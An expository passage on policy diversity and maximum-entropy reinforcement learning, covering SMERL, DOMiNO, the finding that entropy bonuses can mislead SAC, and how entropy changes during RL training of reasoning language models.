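Other methods, like program B, set a performance requirement and maximise variety. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, proposed SMERL, which trains a small set of policies, each with its own label. The system draws a label at random at the start of each run and follows that policy to the end, much as Saridis's designer draws a control law. SMERL maximises the mutual information between the label and the path, subject to every policy's expected reward being within ε of the best. Because the variety is between policies, each policy could be deterministic.

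Another network estimates that information by predicting the label from the states. A policy receives a bonus for visiting states that make its label easy to predict, but only while its reward is within ε of the best. The best reward is taken from an ordinary SAC agent trained beforehand.

The tests used three simulated robots and three kinds of disturbance: an obstacle, a force on a joint, and failing motors. In each changed environment, the system tried each of its five policies once and kept the best. SMERL was at least as robust as SAC in all nine combinations, even when SAC had five policies to choose from. A method that added the variety bonus regardless of performance usually did no better than SMERL, but it did better on a walking robot with failing motors.

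The policies' individual scores show why variety helped. On one robot, the policy that scored best in training was second worst of the five under a force of 300, and the one that scored worst in training was best under a force of 500. All five did badly at 900.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, require each policy to earn at least a set fraction of the best reward, such as 90%. They measure variety by the distance between the policies' average features, such as joint positions and velocities. One policy only maximises reward, and its score is used as the estimate of the best. Each of the others has a multiplier that gives more weight to reward when the policy is below the required fraction and more to variety when it is above. The rule depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, since adding 10 to every reward changes which policies earn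 90% of the best. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that the rule assumes the best reward is positive.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried a fixed weight on variety, and the result jumped from all variety and no quality to all quality and no variety. The jump occurs because the variety measure is convex. Suppose a policy can move any distance x between 0 and 1 away from the reward-maximising one, losing x in reward, and its variety is x². With weight w it maximises wx² − x, so it chooses x = 0 if w is below 1 and x = 1 if w is above 1. Maximising variety with lost reward limited to 0.1 gives x = 0.1, which no fixed weight can produce. Policy entropy avoids this problem because it is strictly concave in the occupancy measure.

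Zahavy and colleagues have no proof that the multipliers converge, because their problem is not convex, but in their tests variety and reward changed smoothly as they lowered the required fraction. Ten policies for a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, or while stamping. The system then tried each policy ten times in changed environments and kept the best. The chosen policy did about as well as a single reward-maximising policy when the changes were small, and scored 1.5 to 2 times as much when they were large. The advantage depends on these trials, which a controller that must succeed the first time cannot run.

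### When entropy misleads

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) studied tasks in which only a narrow range of actions works. In their smallest example, an action is any number from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other to a bad state. In the good state, a second action within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The reward-maximising policy goes to the good state and earns 1.

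At τ = 1, however, the bad state has the higher soft value, because its extra entropy of 2.303 nats outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. The successful actions in the good state cover a range of width 0.2, and a uniform choice over that range has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.609 nats, so the state's soft value is 1 − 1.609 = −0.609. In the bad state the policy can use the whole range, of width 2, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a soft value of −1 + 0.693 = −0.307. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, these values become −0.603 and −0.304 at the first step.

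SAC learned to take actions leading to the bad state, while PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, chose the good state. SAC failed partly because of the shape of its policy. The exact soft-optimal policy would still choose the good state 43% of the time, for an average reward of about −0.15 before discounting. But SAC draws actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which cannot cover the narrow range evenly without sometimes missing it and incurring the penalty of 20. With the distributions SAC learned, the first-step value of going to the good state was −1.696, compared with −0.485 for the bad one.

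The trap also depends on the temperature, because the bad state has the higher soft value only if τ is above 2/ln 10, or 0.869. This is the earlier condition for the most likely action to be optimal, applied to a state where one action in ten is good. At τ = 0.2, the soft-optimal policy would choose the good state more than 99.9% of the time. Narrower ranges of good actions require lower temperatures to avoid the trap. Reducing the width from 0.2 to 0.002 lowers the limit to 0.29. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying the rewards by τ recreates the trap at any temperature.

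They extend the idea to any MDP with continuous actions. At a chosen state, they insert an extra state before each possible next state. In the extra state, one range of actions leads to the original next state and another ends the run. They can set the extra state's soft value by adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward for ending, while leaving the reward-maximising policy unchanged. According to their theorem, the soft-optimal policy at the chosen state can then follow any distribution. Applying the construction at every state can make the soft-optimal policy match the worst policy in the original MDP. The theorem is slightly too general, because the construction cannot separate two actions that have the same reward and the same next-state probabilities.

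This result concerns the optimum, so more data or better training would not help. It proves that such traps can exist at a given temperature, but it does not show how common they are.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six more realistic simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and moving a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. Automatic temperature tuning improved SAC on some of the tasks where PPO was ahead, but SAC did not overtake PPO on any of them.

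At one moment in the vehicle task, the car was leaving the path and needed to brake and steer back. SAC drove on because the soft values of states further off the path included a large entropy bonus. A second Q-network, trained on the same data without the entropy term, assigned higher values to braking and steering back, so the data SAC had collected were sufficient to learn the correct action.

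PPO and SAC differ in more than entropy, so a variant called SAC-AdaEnt gives a cleaner test. It compares the two Q-networks in each state and, where they disagree strongly, updates the policy with the one that leaves out entropy. The policy keeps its bonus for randomness in the current choice. This resembles the two-temperature procedure for treating tied actions equally, with the temperature for later choices set to zero. In the small example, it would raise the probability of the good state from 43% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues made the same change to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations, and higher is better:

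| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic τ | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2715 ± 453 | −6083 ± 1632 | 2998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2078 ± 267 | −4499 ± 864 | 3116 ± 25 |

The quadrotor gives the clearest result, since SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved SAC's loss and varied much less between runs. On the vehicle task, the improvement over SAC is smaller than the standard deviation of SAC's scores. Automatic tuning made SAC worse on both the quadrotor and the hopper, so an entropy floor does not reliably fix the problem. SAC-AdaEnt isn't a practical fix either, because comparing the two sets of Q-values requires good estimates across the whole range of actions. Zhang and colleagues offer it only as a test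 of their explanation.

The same distortion helped on other tasks. In the wall task, the agent earns reward for getting closer to a goal on the far side of a wall. SAC found the way round, but PPO learned to move straight towards the wall and then became less random, so it never did. Under SAC, the hopping robot leaned forward into a risky posture that had low ordinary Q-values at that stage but later led to higher rewards. In both tasks the entropy bonus helped the agent find better actions during training, and a controller that already knew the best actions would not need it for that.

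### Entropy in language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so for a given prompt the policy entropy and the path entropy are the same.

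Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula relates a model's entropy H to its test score R during training:

R = b − a exp(H).

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models with three algorithms and no entropy control. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A formula relating score to entropy H, fitted to the first 36 updates, predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. At H = 0, the formula gives a predicted maximum score of b − a, where a and b are fitted constants.

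If the expected cost J is −R, this becomes a measured entropy-cost curve, H = ln((J + b)/a). It is concave, like H*(K), but it records the entropy observed at each score during training, which need not be the highest attainable. The difference is clearest at the fitted score ceiling, where the fitted entropy is zero. If a better score is possible, some random policy could match the ceiling with more entropy. If the ceiling is the best possible score and only one policy attains it, H*(K) would be vertical there, whereas the fitted curve has a slope of 1/a.

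Entropy falls because training mostly raises the probability of answers that are already likely. For a small update, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to minus the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage, which is how much better it does than average. With two possible answers, training lowers entropy if the model already gives the right one 90% of the time. If it gives the right one 10% of the time, entropy rises until that probability reaches 50%, then falls. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. The model may become nearly deterministic before it has found the better answers, though low entropy is not a fault in itself.

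Their remedies act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of a training library's documentation, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. With a 32-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 45.8, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 38.6, 40.4 and 40.6. When entropy under ordinary training reached its plateau, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. The fitted ceiling therefore applies only to training without entropy control.

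But more entropy does not always improve performance. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that models tend to check their own work when entropy is high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy fell furthest also had the least accurate confidence. By contrast, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for low entropy, without giving it any correct answers. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) changed entropy by adjusting the limits on each update and found that performance was best when entropy stayed in a stable middle range. Given these conflicting findings, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether entropy directly affects performance.

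*TRE* (2026) reports that a mild entropy bonus helps with short outputs and harms long ones. One likely reason is that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37%.

A fixed weight on entropy is hard to choose, so some recent methods set an entropy target instead. *PAEC* (2026) describes one called Adaptive Entropy Regularization, which sets the target relative to the model's initial entropy and adjusts the weight during training, much as SAC adjusts its temperature. PAEC's own method selects where in a response to allow randomness, since a few choices can determine the rest of a solution. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a rule similar to Adaptive Entropy Regularization for image generators, measuring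 entropy as a fraction of its maximum, ln n.

As with SAC, setting an entropy target does not fix the score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without entropy bonuses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but exploration was undirected, and accuracy fluctuated instead of improving steadily.
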